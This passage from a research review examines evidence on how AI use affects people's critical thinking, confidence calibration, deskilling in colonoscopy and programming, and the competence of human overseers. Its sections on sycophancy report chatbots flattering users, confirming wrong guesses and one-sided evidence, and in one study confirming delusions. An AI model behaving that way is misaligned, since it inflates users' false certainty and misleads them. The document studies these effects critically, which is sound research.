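Reviews that directly address critical thinking have little evidence to draw on. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Application of AI-Generated Content in Medical Education*, searched one database for studies of how AI affects medical students' critical thinking and included 24 papers. They conclude that AI gives students useful resources but that relying on it too much may weaken their thinking. Only three of the papers were randomised trials, while six were reviews, commentaries or expert opinion. The most alarming claim, that AI may cause "progressive cognitive decline", comes from one of those reviews. They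 also cite, as evidence of harm to students' thinking, a paper on how well GPT models do in the German medical licensing exam. Their conclusion may be right, but these papers mostly show that medical educators are worried about AI.

None of the school and university trials described here reports whether students reasoned better in a subject the AI had not taught. Some schools could check this using exams their pupils already take. The Tennessee district, for example, also tests its pupils in English, and Oreopoulos and Low used earlier English scores to check that their groups were similar at the start. Comparing the groups' later English scores would be a crude test of far transfer.

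## Confidence and calibration after working with AI

People need to know how far to trust their own judgement so that they can check the answers they are most likely to get wrong. Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. For example, a person could answer 100 questions and say how sure she is of each answer, and her confidence could then be compared with how often she was right.

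| How sure she is | Number of answers | Right answers if well calibrated | Right answers if overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 11 |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 20 |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 34 |
| Total | 100 | 81 | 65 |

Her average confidence is 81%. If she is right 65% of the time, the gap between her average confidence and her accuracy is 16 percentage points. This gap can hide errors that cancel out, for instance if she is too sure when she says 90% and not sure enough when she says 60%. Many researchers therefore measure the size of the gap at each level of confidence and average the results, which gives the expected calibration error.

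Another common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The crowd of human forecasters in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) averaged 0.19.

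### More often right, but worse calibrated

The Brier score depends on how much people know as well as on their calibration, so it can improve while calibration gets worse. Suppose someone working alone is right 70% of the time and 75% sure of every answer. With an AI, she is right 85% of the time and 97% sure. The gap between her confidence and her accuracy has grown from 5 points to 12, but her Brier score has improved:

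- Alone: 0.70 × (0.75 − 1)² + 0.30 × (0.75 − 0)² = 0.21
- With the AI: 0.85 × (0.97 − 1)² + 0.15 × (0.97 − 0)² = 0.14

Suppose someone answering 100 questions alone expects to make 25 mistakes and makes 30. With AI, she expects three and makes 15. She should use the AI if all that matters is the number of right answers. But because she expects so few mistakes, she has less reason to look for the ones that remain.

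Her 97% is confidence in answers she produced with the AI, and she may have taken it over from the AI. Separately, she may become surer of her own judgement and stay that way after the AI is gone. This could make her calibration better or worse, depending on how sure she was to begin with. Calibration transfer would mean that her confidence matches her accuracy better on new questions she answers alone.

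### Confidence in an answer the AI helped with

How an AI words an answer affects how much people trust it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people in the United States a chatbot's answers to exam and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People were more confident in answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) than in those with short ones. They were least confident when the chatbot gave only an answer and a statement of confidence.

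Long explanations did not help people tell the models' right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, people were more confident in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

Steyvers and colleagues also found that people overestimated the AI's accuracy, but this finding is less informative. The researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Anyone who expected the chatbot to do as well as usual would have looked overconfident. The models are also old now. The result about length is more convincing because it compares different explanations for the same pool of questions.

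Adopting an AI's level of confidence can be reasonable. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people predicted from details such as age and occupation whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right 80% of the time and, on average, 80% confident. Ninety of the participants could revise their answers after seeing the AI's prediction. Their average confidence typically differed from the AI's by about eight percentage points in their first answers and about three in their final answers. Most of those final answers agreed with the AI's, so confidence of about 80% was roughly justified.

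People can also learn to discount an overconfident AI. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants working with one at first believed 62% of its wrong answers. In later trials, they believed only 19% of the wrong answers but still believed 92% of the right ones. This is useful knowledge about a particular AI, but it doesn't show that people know their own limits any better.

### Do people overrate themselves more with AI?

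In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants with ChatGPT had to send it at least one message per problem. Afterwards, everyone estimated how many they had solved. The second of the two studies had 452 participants and its own group without AI, and participants could earn money by estimating accurately.

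| Group in the second study | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People who used ChatGPT solved more problems than people who didn't, but both groups overestimated how many they had solved by the same amount. So the headline of Aalto University's summary, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is misleading. Koch (2026) makes a similar claim in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, writing that the gap between performance and self-assessment widens with AI.

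The first study gives that claim some support. It compared 246 people using ChatGPT with 3,543 people from earlier research who had solved the same problems without AI. In the researchers' model, the AI users' tendency to overrate themselves was about twice as strong. But the two samples came from different projects, so the second study is the better comparison. Its researchers recruited 250 people for each group, but they excluded 43 from the group without AI and only five from the AI group, mostly for finishing too quickly. This could bias the comparison, because people who rush may judge themselves differently.

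Without ChatGPT, weak performers overrated themselves much more than strong ones, but in the researchers' model this pattern largely disappeared when people used it. ChatGPT did not help people tell which of their answers were wrong. They scored 62% with it and 61% without it on the measure that Steyvers and colleagues used, where guessing gives 50%.

Most participants also had little conversation with the AI. In the first study, about three-quarters of the messages were mostly text copied from the problems, so the researchers set them aside. People who argue with an AI about its reasoning might judge their own answers differently.

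### Flattery and false certainty

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how this could make even a perfectly rational person too confident.

Suppose you see the numbers 2-4-6 and have to work out the rule behind them. You guess "even numbers going up by two", but the rule is just "even numbers". You tell an AI your guess, and it offers 8-10-12 as another example, which fits both rules. With numbers up to 100, 48 three-number sequences fit your guess and 125,000 fit the true rule. If someone had picked the example at random from the sequences that fit the rule, 8-10-12 would be about 2,600 times more likely if your guess were right than if the rule were "even numbers", so you should become much more confident. But if the AI picked it to match your guess, it is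 no evidence for your guess over the true rule.

In an experiment by Batista and Griffiths, 557 people stated a guess and their confidence in each of three rounds. GPT-5.1 supplied new examples between rounds.

| How the AI chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
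| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With no instructions about how to choose examples, GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as when it was told to confirm people's guesses. It raised confidence by only five points, but the bigger problem is that about 94% of its users were wrong and had been given little reason to doubt themselves. More people dropped out before the last rating in the random group (16%) than in the group whose guesses the AI confirmed (2%), but this could hardly explain such a large difference in confidence.

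Number puzzles are unlike most of what people discuss with chatbots. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political issues with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans either talked about pets or discussed gun control with one of three chatbots. One was an ordinary chatbot, one was told to validate their views, and one was told to question them. Across the experiments, flattering chatbots made people more certain and their views more extreme, while disagreeable ones did the opposite.

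The third experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation. The facts were the main reason people became more certain, while validation was the main reason they enjoyed the conversation. This fits the persuasion experiments, in which facts also accounted for most of the effect. Removing validation from a chatbot's replies might therefore do little for its users' calibration if it still selects evidence that favors their views.

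Flattery also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, even though a short chat about politics can't have made them more intelligent. This comes closer to a change in general self-confidence, but the effect may not last long after the conversation.

Personal disputes often have no correct answer to compare confidence with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In an experiment described in an earlier version of the paper, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more neutral AI over eight rounds. Flattery made them less willing to repair the conflict. Someone told only that they were right may never hear the other person's side, which they would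 need in order to judge how sure they should be.

### Does the confidence outlast the AI?

The income experiment by Li and colleagues also tested whether an AI's confidence still affects people after they stop working with it. The 270 participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with the AI and 40 more alone, on different cases each time. Their average confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's while they worked with it. The gap widened again in the last stage but was still smaller than at the start (*d* = 0.30).

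This was bad for most people's calibration, because they were right only about 64% of the time without help. In the last stage, 194 of the 270 were overconfident but still less sure than the AI, so moving closer to its 80% confidence would take their confidence further from their accuracy. For the 29 who were surer than the AI, moving towards its confidence would improve their calibration.

However, the experiment had no group that worked without AI throughout. Most people started out less confident than the AI, so their confidence would also have moved closer to the AI's if it had grown with practice alone. Li and colleagues point out that some people who had been more confident than the AI became less confident. But very high confidence ratings tend to fall anyway when people repeat a task, so this doesn't settle whether the AI caused the change.

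Other studies suggest that people don't always take credit for what the AI did. In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, people's average estimate of how many of the 20 problems they could solve without ChatGPT was 11.6 both before and after they used it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who did a task without relying on AI advice became more confident in themselves, while people who asked for advice became more confident in the AI. They chose whether to ask, so the groups may have differed from the start.

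The Othello players who had used AI, by contrast, thought more highly of their solo play. Whether using AI raises self-confidence may depend on how much people feel they contributed. Othello players make every move themselves, even with a coach, whereas people who paste a logic problem into ChatGPT know that ChatGPT solved it. No experiment here tested this explanation.

### Calibration on new questions, without the AI

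Few researchers have tested calibration transfer. The best experiment is *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), in which 300 people with no medical training looked at pictures of white blood cells and judged how likely each was to be a type of immature cell that can be a sign of cancer:

1. They judged 100 cells and saw the correct answer after each one.
2. They judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each one instead.
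3. They judged 180 cells with neither, for a bonus that depended on their Brier score. The main analysis used 120 of these, leaving out repeats.

The AI was right about 94% of the time. The researchers showed its predictions to three groups of 100 in different ways. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities that matched its accuracy and were therefore usually close to 0% or 100%. A third saw only the label "blast" (the immature cell) or "non-blast".

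| What people saw from the AI | Calibration error before the AI | Calibration error after the AI | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 0.063 | 0.041 | +3.8 |
| Well-calibrated probabilities | 0.062 | Little change | +3.0 |
| Labels only | 0.067 | Little change | +2.6 |

Calibration error here is the calibration component of the Brier score, and zero is perfect. Only the people who saw the cautious probabilities improved, and their change was clearly better than that of either other group. Their expected calibration error, a simpler measure of the average gap between how sure they were and how often they were right, fell by 4.6 percentage points.

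This is calibration transfer as defined earlier, but of a limited kind. At the start, people in all three groups were much too confident. Those who saw a cautious AI became less confident in general, but they did not get detectably better than the other groups at recognising which cells were hard to judge. For example, someone who is right about 70% of the time becomes better calibrated if she lowers her stated confidence from 95% to 85% on every answer, but she still doesn't know which answers to check.

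The experiment also supports the idea that people take on an AI's level of confidence, because the groups differed only in how the AI's predictions looked. If so, a cautious AI could harm people who already doubt themselves too much by making them even less confident.

Participants did all this in one session of about an hour, using pictures and percentages rather than conversation, so the researchers don't know whether the improvement lasts or carries over to other tasks. No experiment described here tests calibration days after ordinary chatbot conversations.

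Forecasting would be a good way to study calibration, because forecasters state probabilities that can be checked against what happens. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger and Park, 2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions. Those with either of two advanced AI assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model. One of these assistants improved accuracy even though it had been set up to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen.

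But people could consult the assistants throughout, so the study doesn't show whether the probabilities they would give on their own became more realistic. None of the studies here retested forecasters later without AI.

### The feedback that conversations leave out

Researchers were trying to teach calibration long before chatbots. According to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, telling people after each question whether they were right does not improve their calibration. One likely reason is that a single result is weak evidence about calibration. If you are 90% sure and are wrong, you may have been overconfident, or this may have been the one time in ten when you should expect to be wrong.

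Most earlier training therefore combined teaching by an expert with feedback on each person's overall pattern of errors. A trainer might tell someone that when she says she is 90% sure, she is right only 70% of the time. Estimating such a pattern often takes 100 or more answers.

Ordinary conversations with AI provide almost no feedback on whether a user's confidence is justified. Users rarely say how sure they are before they ask, and often nobody checks the answer later. When someone does check, the answer usually combines the user's thinking with the AI's, so it is hard to tell who made any mistake. An AI that corrects a user tells her she is wrong about one thing, but not how often she is wrong when she feels that sure. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) names the lack of feedback as one reason people evaluate themselves superficially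 when they use AI. It adds that quick, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that normally makes people stop and check.

Half of the participants in the income experiment got feedback. After each prediction, they saw whether they were right and, while they had the AI, whether it was right too. For them, the shift towards the AI's confidence in the last stage was small and not statistically significant (*d* = 0.18), compared with 0.41 for people without feedback. Being told they were wrong about a third of the time may have stopped them from feeling as sure as the AI. The smaller shift suggests feedback can limit an AI's influence on self-confidence, but it doesn't show that people ended up better calibrated than they started.

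A chatbot could give the fuller kind of feedback fairly easily. It could ask users for their own answer and how sure they are before it helps, then show them a table like the one at the start of this section after 100 questions with known answers. Users would have to tolerate being asked, and the feedback would cover only questions whose answers can be checked. None of the experiments described here tested such a chatbot.

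## Surveys, usage records and workplaces: what long use is associated with

Apart from a few school trials, the experiments described so far lasted minutes or weeks. To study people who have used AI for months or years, researchers have mostly relied on surveys, chat records and hospital data. They rarely decided who used the AI or how much, so if heavy users reason worse, AI may have weakened their reasoning, or people who reason poorly may be more inclined to use it.

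### Heavier users say they think less critically

*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and found that those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, with a correlation of −0.49.

The paper describes its measure as based partly on a standard critical-thinking test, but all eight questions in its appendix ask people to describe themselves, for example by saying how often they compare sources, rather than test their reasoning. Four of the eight are about AI, including how often people question the motives behind information that AI tools share. Someone who trusts AI will score lower on those four even if they read newspapers critically. So part of the correlation may just mean that people who use AI a lot also trust it. The survey also counted virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as AI tools, so a heavy user may rarely have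 talked with a chatbot.

The paper's numbers also have problems. Another table gives the same correlation as −0.68. The weaker correlation may belong to a single question about evaluating sources, for which the text reports −0.494. Gerlich cites a table as showing lower critical-thinking scores at higher levels of AI use, but that table has no row for AI use. In a published *Correction* (2025), Gerlich replaced a different table that had been a duplicate, and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. But the new table, about how often people do mentally demanding activities, has the same figures for education as the table of critical-thinking scores. Two different outcomes should not produce identical results, so at least one table still seems to be wrong.

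Gerlich also interviewed 50 of the participants, and some worried that they were losing the ability to think things through. They may be right, but people are poor judges of their own learning and probably also of any decline in their abilities.

### How much could weaker reasoners explain?

In principle, differences in who uses AI heavily could account for the whole association between heavy use and reasoning scores. Suppose that AI has no effect on anyone's reasoning, and that of 1,000 people, 500 score 70 on a reasoning test and 500 score 50. The two groups otherwise differ only in how likely they are to use AI heavily.

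| Heavy users among weak reasoners | Heavy users among strong reasoners | Heavy users' average score | Light users' average score | Correlation between heavy use and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 58 | 62 | −0.2 |
| 75% | 25% | 55 | 65 | −0.5 |

In the last row, heavy users score ten points lower although AI has had no effect on them. For that to happen, weak reasoners would have to be three times as likely as strong ones to use AI heavily, which is a big difference. The smaller difference in the middle row produces less than half the correlation Gerlich found.

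Some evidence suggests that people do sort themselves this way. People with poorer memories offload more, and in the second fractions experiment, people who ignored the AI did better afterwards than a control group that never had it. So at least some of the link in Gerlich's survey probably comes from who chooses to use AI.

Age and education could also produce a link between AI use and lower critical-thinking scores. Younger people used AI more and gave themselves lower scores, but they might have scored themselves lower before chatbots existed too. Education seems to matter less. Going by the correlations Gerlich reports, comparing only people with the same level of education would weaken the correlation from −0.49 to about −0.42. The survey did not measure how well people reasoned before they started using AI, and adjustments like these cannot make up for that.

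Gerlich argues that AI use leads people to offload mental work, which weakens their critical thinking, and a statistical analysis of the survey fits this sequence. But everyone answered all the questions at one time, so the same correlations could appear if people who dislike hard thinking are drawn both to AI and to looking things up.

### Workers who trust the AI report thinking less

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week to describe three tasks they had used it for. For each task, the workers said whether they had thought critically and whether AI had changed the effort required for six kinds of mental work. They also rated their confidence in the AI and in themselves.

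Survey respondents reported thinking critically in 59% of the 936 usable examples. They mostly said that AI had reduced the effort, with the share saying so ranging from 79% for understanding and organising ideas to 55% for evaluating them.

Workers who were more confident that the AI could do a task were less likely to report thinking critically. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with about half the odds, for example a 43% chance instead of 60%. Workers who were more confident in their own ability were more likely to report critical thinking, though the link was weaker (about 30% higher odds per point). Those with more confidence in the AI also reported less effort in five of the six kinds of mental work. Those with more confidence in themselves reported more effort in applying and evaluating what the AI produced.

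Trust may make people careless, or an easy task could produce both the trust and the lack of thought. Someone who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a social media post can reasonably expect a decent result and has little to think about. The researchers adjusted for the broad type of task, such as creating something or finding information, but not for its difficulty or how much a mistake would matter. When workers explained why they didn't think critically, 55 mentioned trivial tasks and 44 mentioned a lack of time. One sales representative had a daily quota to meet and said there wasn't "much room to ponder over the result".

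Self-report is a particular problem here. Lee and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes confused using less effort overall with using less effort to think critically. Workers also had to compare a task they remembered with one they had not done to say whether AI had saved effort. Someone who accepted a bad answer without noticing can't report the mistake.

Even accurate answers would describe how people think while they have the AI, and nobody was tested without it. A worker who doesn't check the summary of a meeting may still be able to check a contract. Workers also said they spent less effort finding information and more verifying it. After a few years they could be worse at finding information and better at verifying it, which a single question about critical thinking wouldn't show.

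### Conversations in which people hand over judgement

Researchers can use chat records to see what people actually typed. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, or in which users let the AI make moral judgements or personal decisions for them:

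1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on three scales.
3. For moderate and severe cases, the larger model looked for signs that something had gone wrong, such as a user regretting a message they had sent.
4. Software grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

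| What might happen | Example of a severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user forms false beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| The user hands over moral judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| The user hands over personal decisions | The AI makes many decisions in different parts of the user's life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

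These rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study. Even if no conversation appeared in more than one row, only about one in 50 would be moderate or severe. But the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1% in those about software development. In one pattern, users asked what to say to a romantic interest, apparently sent the AI's words with little or no change, and came back for the next message, sometimes over more than 100 exchanges.

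The rates are rough estimates. Claude's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but there were only four levels, so a rater who called every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases. The one in 6,000 figure also counts conversations rather than people, and a few people may account for many of the conversations.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users rated moderate and severe cases more favourably than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted on the AI's words or judgements against their own values, but this is partly a result of the method, which counted regret as one of those signs. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave above-average ratings, presumably because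 they didn't know it was false. A high rating is therefore poor evidence that a conversation left someone thinking clearly.

The study does not show that handing over judgement weakens it, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately and could not see whether anyone became less able to decide alone. People in distress were more likely to hand over decisions, and the distress may have come first. Cases became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but different people may have been leaving ratings by then. Sharma and colleagues also distinguish deskilling from disempowerment. By their definition, someone can lose a skill without being disempowered if they don't need it to see the world accurately or act on their values.

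### Four weekly conversations

To see whether repeated conversations change people, researchers have to follow the same individuals over time. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides such data on 770 Italian adults. Once a week for four weeks, each participant had a ten-turn conversation with one of four AI models about climate change, anxiety about maths or health misinformation, keeping the same topic and model throughout. On-screen cards encouraged participants to challenge the AI, and hidden instructions told the AI to point out fallacies in the participant's first message.

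Before every conversation, participants rated statements such as "I prefer complex problems over simple ones" from the Need for Cognition scale, which measures how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Carrillo and colleagues checked that the scale worked in much the same way each week, so the scores are comparable. They describe the data but don't report whether scores or opinions changed. Other researchers could use the ratings to test whether participants' enjoyment of effortful thinking changed.

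Even a clear rise would be hard to interpret, because the study had no comparison group that didn't use AI. The final rating also came before the fourth conversation, so it could reflect only the first three. Fewer than a third of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four weeks. People who enjoy thinking may be more willing to argue with a chatbot for a month, though comparing each person with their own earlier ratings would partly correct for this.

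The data on opinions have a different weakness. After each conversation, people said how much it had changed their opinion, which is less reliable than asking for their opinion before and after. They also had to write at least 50 words about what they now thought. The sample answer printed in the paper is a list of the causes of climate change that reads as if it were copied from a reference page. Anyone using these answers to study reasoning would first need to check whether the participants wrote them.

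### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which they find at least one. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. This is a visual task with no conversation, so it offers at best indirect evidence of how chatbots affect reasoning. But it involves experts who had the skill before the AI arrived, while most of the experiments with students do not.

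Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. In the second period, the date of the procedure determined whether the doctor used AI.

| Period | AI used in the procedure | Procedures | Found at least one adenoma |
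|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The study compared the same centres before and after they introduced AI, so a tendency for weaker doctors to adopt AI can't easily explain the drop. Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

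Deskilling is a plausible explanation. Doctors who get used to a machine marking growths may search the screen less carefully when it is off. But there are others:

- The doctors may have been busier. The study includes 1,382 procedures after AI arrived, compared with 795 in the same length of time before. Rushed doctors could miss more, with or without AI.
- The patients may have had fewer adenomas. Patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of younger ones, so who comes in matters a lot. The researchers adjusted for age, but patients can also differ in why they needed the examination.
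- A different mix of the 19 doctors may have done the unaided procedures in the second period.
- Something else may have changed over those months. There were no centres without AI to compare with.

The last row of the table shows that doctors found fewer adenomas with AI than they had previously found alone, even though AI usually helps doctors find more. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have had less time. The doctors may also have become less attentive in general, with the AI making up for only part of that. We can't tell from this study which of these explanations are right.

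Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the AI, which they could drop after a few weeks without it. A habit would be no better for patients in the meantime, but it would need a different remedy from a lost skill. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, quotes Budzyń and colleagues as concluding only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" unaided detection. The Decoder, a technology news site, also notes that the study covered a single AI system.

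Other evidence from colonoscopy points the opposite way. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal. AI could plausibly train doctors by giving them immediate feedback each time it marks a growth they had overlooked. Few chatbot users get such clear feedback. Whether doctors learn from the AI's marks or rely on them may depend on whether they search the screen themselves first.

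### How this compares with the experiments

In both the colonoscopy study and the fractions experiments, people did worse without an AI that had been doing part of the task. But the doctors may have lost some of a skill they already had, while the fractions participants mostly missed out on practice.

Gerlich's survey found a difference in the same direction, but a much larger one. Its correlation of −0.49 corresponds to a gap of about one standard deviation between heavy and light users, compared with 0.20 SD in the better of the two fractions experiments. But much of that gap probably comes from how the survey measured critical thinking and who chooses to use AI, rather than from any effect of AI itself.

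Like the experiments, the chat records and the survey of workers show that people differ greatly in how much of their thinking they hand over to AI.

### What a long randomised study would have to do

Researchers would need to test people's reasoning, then randomly assign them to different ways of using AI for a year or more. One group might use a chatbot that gives answers, and another might use one that asks users to try first. A third group would do certain tasks without AI. The final test, taken without AI, should include problems in subjects that participants had not discussed with the AI.

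It would be hard to keep people in their groups. Someone assigned to work without AI can open a chatbot on their phone, and few people would give up AI for a year. The researchers could pay people to avoid it for a few specific tasks, and would have to record what everyone actually used. They should still compare the groups as assigned, because comparing those who complied with those who didn't could again confuse the effects of AI with differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't.

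The study would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD, researchers would need about 1,570 people per group. If only half of the participants changed their behaviour, the average difference might shrink to 0.05 SD, and researchers would need about 6,300 per group. A good test at the start could roughly halve the number needed by accounting for existing differences in ability, but dropouts would raise it again.

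Hospitals are easier to study because they often introduce AI on a fixed date. If the dates were assigned at random, researchers could compare centres that already had AI with centres still waiting for it, which would control for seasonal changes and most other trends. They could then switch the AI off for a month and track detection week by week. A quick recovery would suggest doctors had only changed their habits, while a slow one would suggest they had lost some skill and had to relearn it.

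## Keeping human overseers competent

Organisations often make a person responsible for checking an AI system that does important work. Deferring to a reliable AI makes sense for many users, but not for this overseer, who has to be able to reason well without it.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in factories and aircraft cockpits. An operator who used to control a chemical process by hand now watches a computer do it and takes over if something goes wrong.

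Skills fade without use, so even an experienced operator may be out of practice by the time she has to take over from an automated system. She will also need more skill than usual, because something has gone wrong. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, since people learn how a process behaves by working with it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack these operators' skills.

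Watching the computer is difficult too. People cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Having them write down the readings doesn't help, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Companies also install the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether its decisions are right, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

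*Ironies of Automation* is an argument based on earlier research, not an experiment, and steadying a chemical process is very different from judging a piece of reasoning. Someone overseeing an AI may also have hours to recheck something, while a plant operator may have minutes. But the basic problem has lasted. Strauch gave a later paper the same title, with the subtitle "still unresolved after all these years".

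Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training operators, because they get little practice on the job.

### What an overseer has to be able to do

If an AI reads a company's accounts and recommends a loan, the overseer may have to notice that the AI counted a one-off sale as regular income. She also has to judge whether the AI's reasons support lending, and know when to doubt her own judgement, for example if she knows too little about the industry to approve the loan alone.

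The evidence on noticing errors is discouraging but weak. People who checked news with an accurate chatbot for a month did not get detectably better at spotting fakes on their own. The Polish doctors found fewer growths when working without AI after it was introduced than they had before, though AI may not have caused the decline.

The evidence on judging arguments is stronger. In conversations about British politics, people could hardly tell when their partner's claims were inaccurate, and AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. So an overseer shouldn't approve something just because the AI's explanation sounds convincing.

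People are also poor at knowing when to doubt their own answers. People who solved logic problems, with or without ChatGPT, were overconfident and could barely tell which of their answers were wrong.

Apart from the doctors, few of these people were experts or had a professional reason to look for mistakes. Trained overseers may do better.

### Programmers who learned with AI

People have to learn the skill of checking before they can lose it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether AI gets in the way of that learning. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in a fellowship programme there.

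They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The experiment had three steps:

1. Everyone did a short warm-up task without AI.
2. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, such as writing a timer that prints every second while other code runs. A random half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the full solution if asked. Both groups had instructions and web search.
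3. Everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI. It had 14 questions about finding errors, reading code and understanding the main concepts.

According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group averaged 67%. The difference is 0.74 standard deviations, but because the sample was so small, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group finished only about two minutes faster, which could easily be due to chance.

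The largest gap was on debugging, which means finding out what is wrong with code and why. This is worrying because someone who oversees AI-written code needs that skill most. The control group plausibly did better because they got more practice. The typical programmer in that group ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix them alone. Some were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio works. However, Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, so the debugging result is less certain than the overall one.

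The AI users missed practice, as in the fractions experiments, but nobody lost a skill they already had. They also had little reason to learn, since the researchers paid everyone a flat $150 and told them to work as fast as possible. A programmer who expected to maintain the code for years might have used the same assistant differently. However, newer AI agents could reduce learning further, because they can write whole programs with less human involvement.

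Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
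| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows did about as well as the control group, while the other 12 did much worse. The two highest scorers had the AI write their code, as people in the fourth row did, but then asked questions about it. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference. These results suggest that what matters is working to understand the code, whoever writes it.

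But the groups are tiny and, as in the fractions and Othello experiments, people chose how to use the AI, so those who kept asking it to fix their code may have been struggling already.

### Working code that its owner doesn't understand

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied a more demanding kind of AI assistance by having 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

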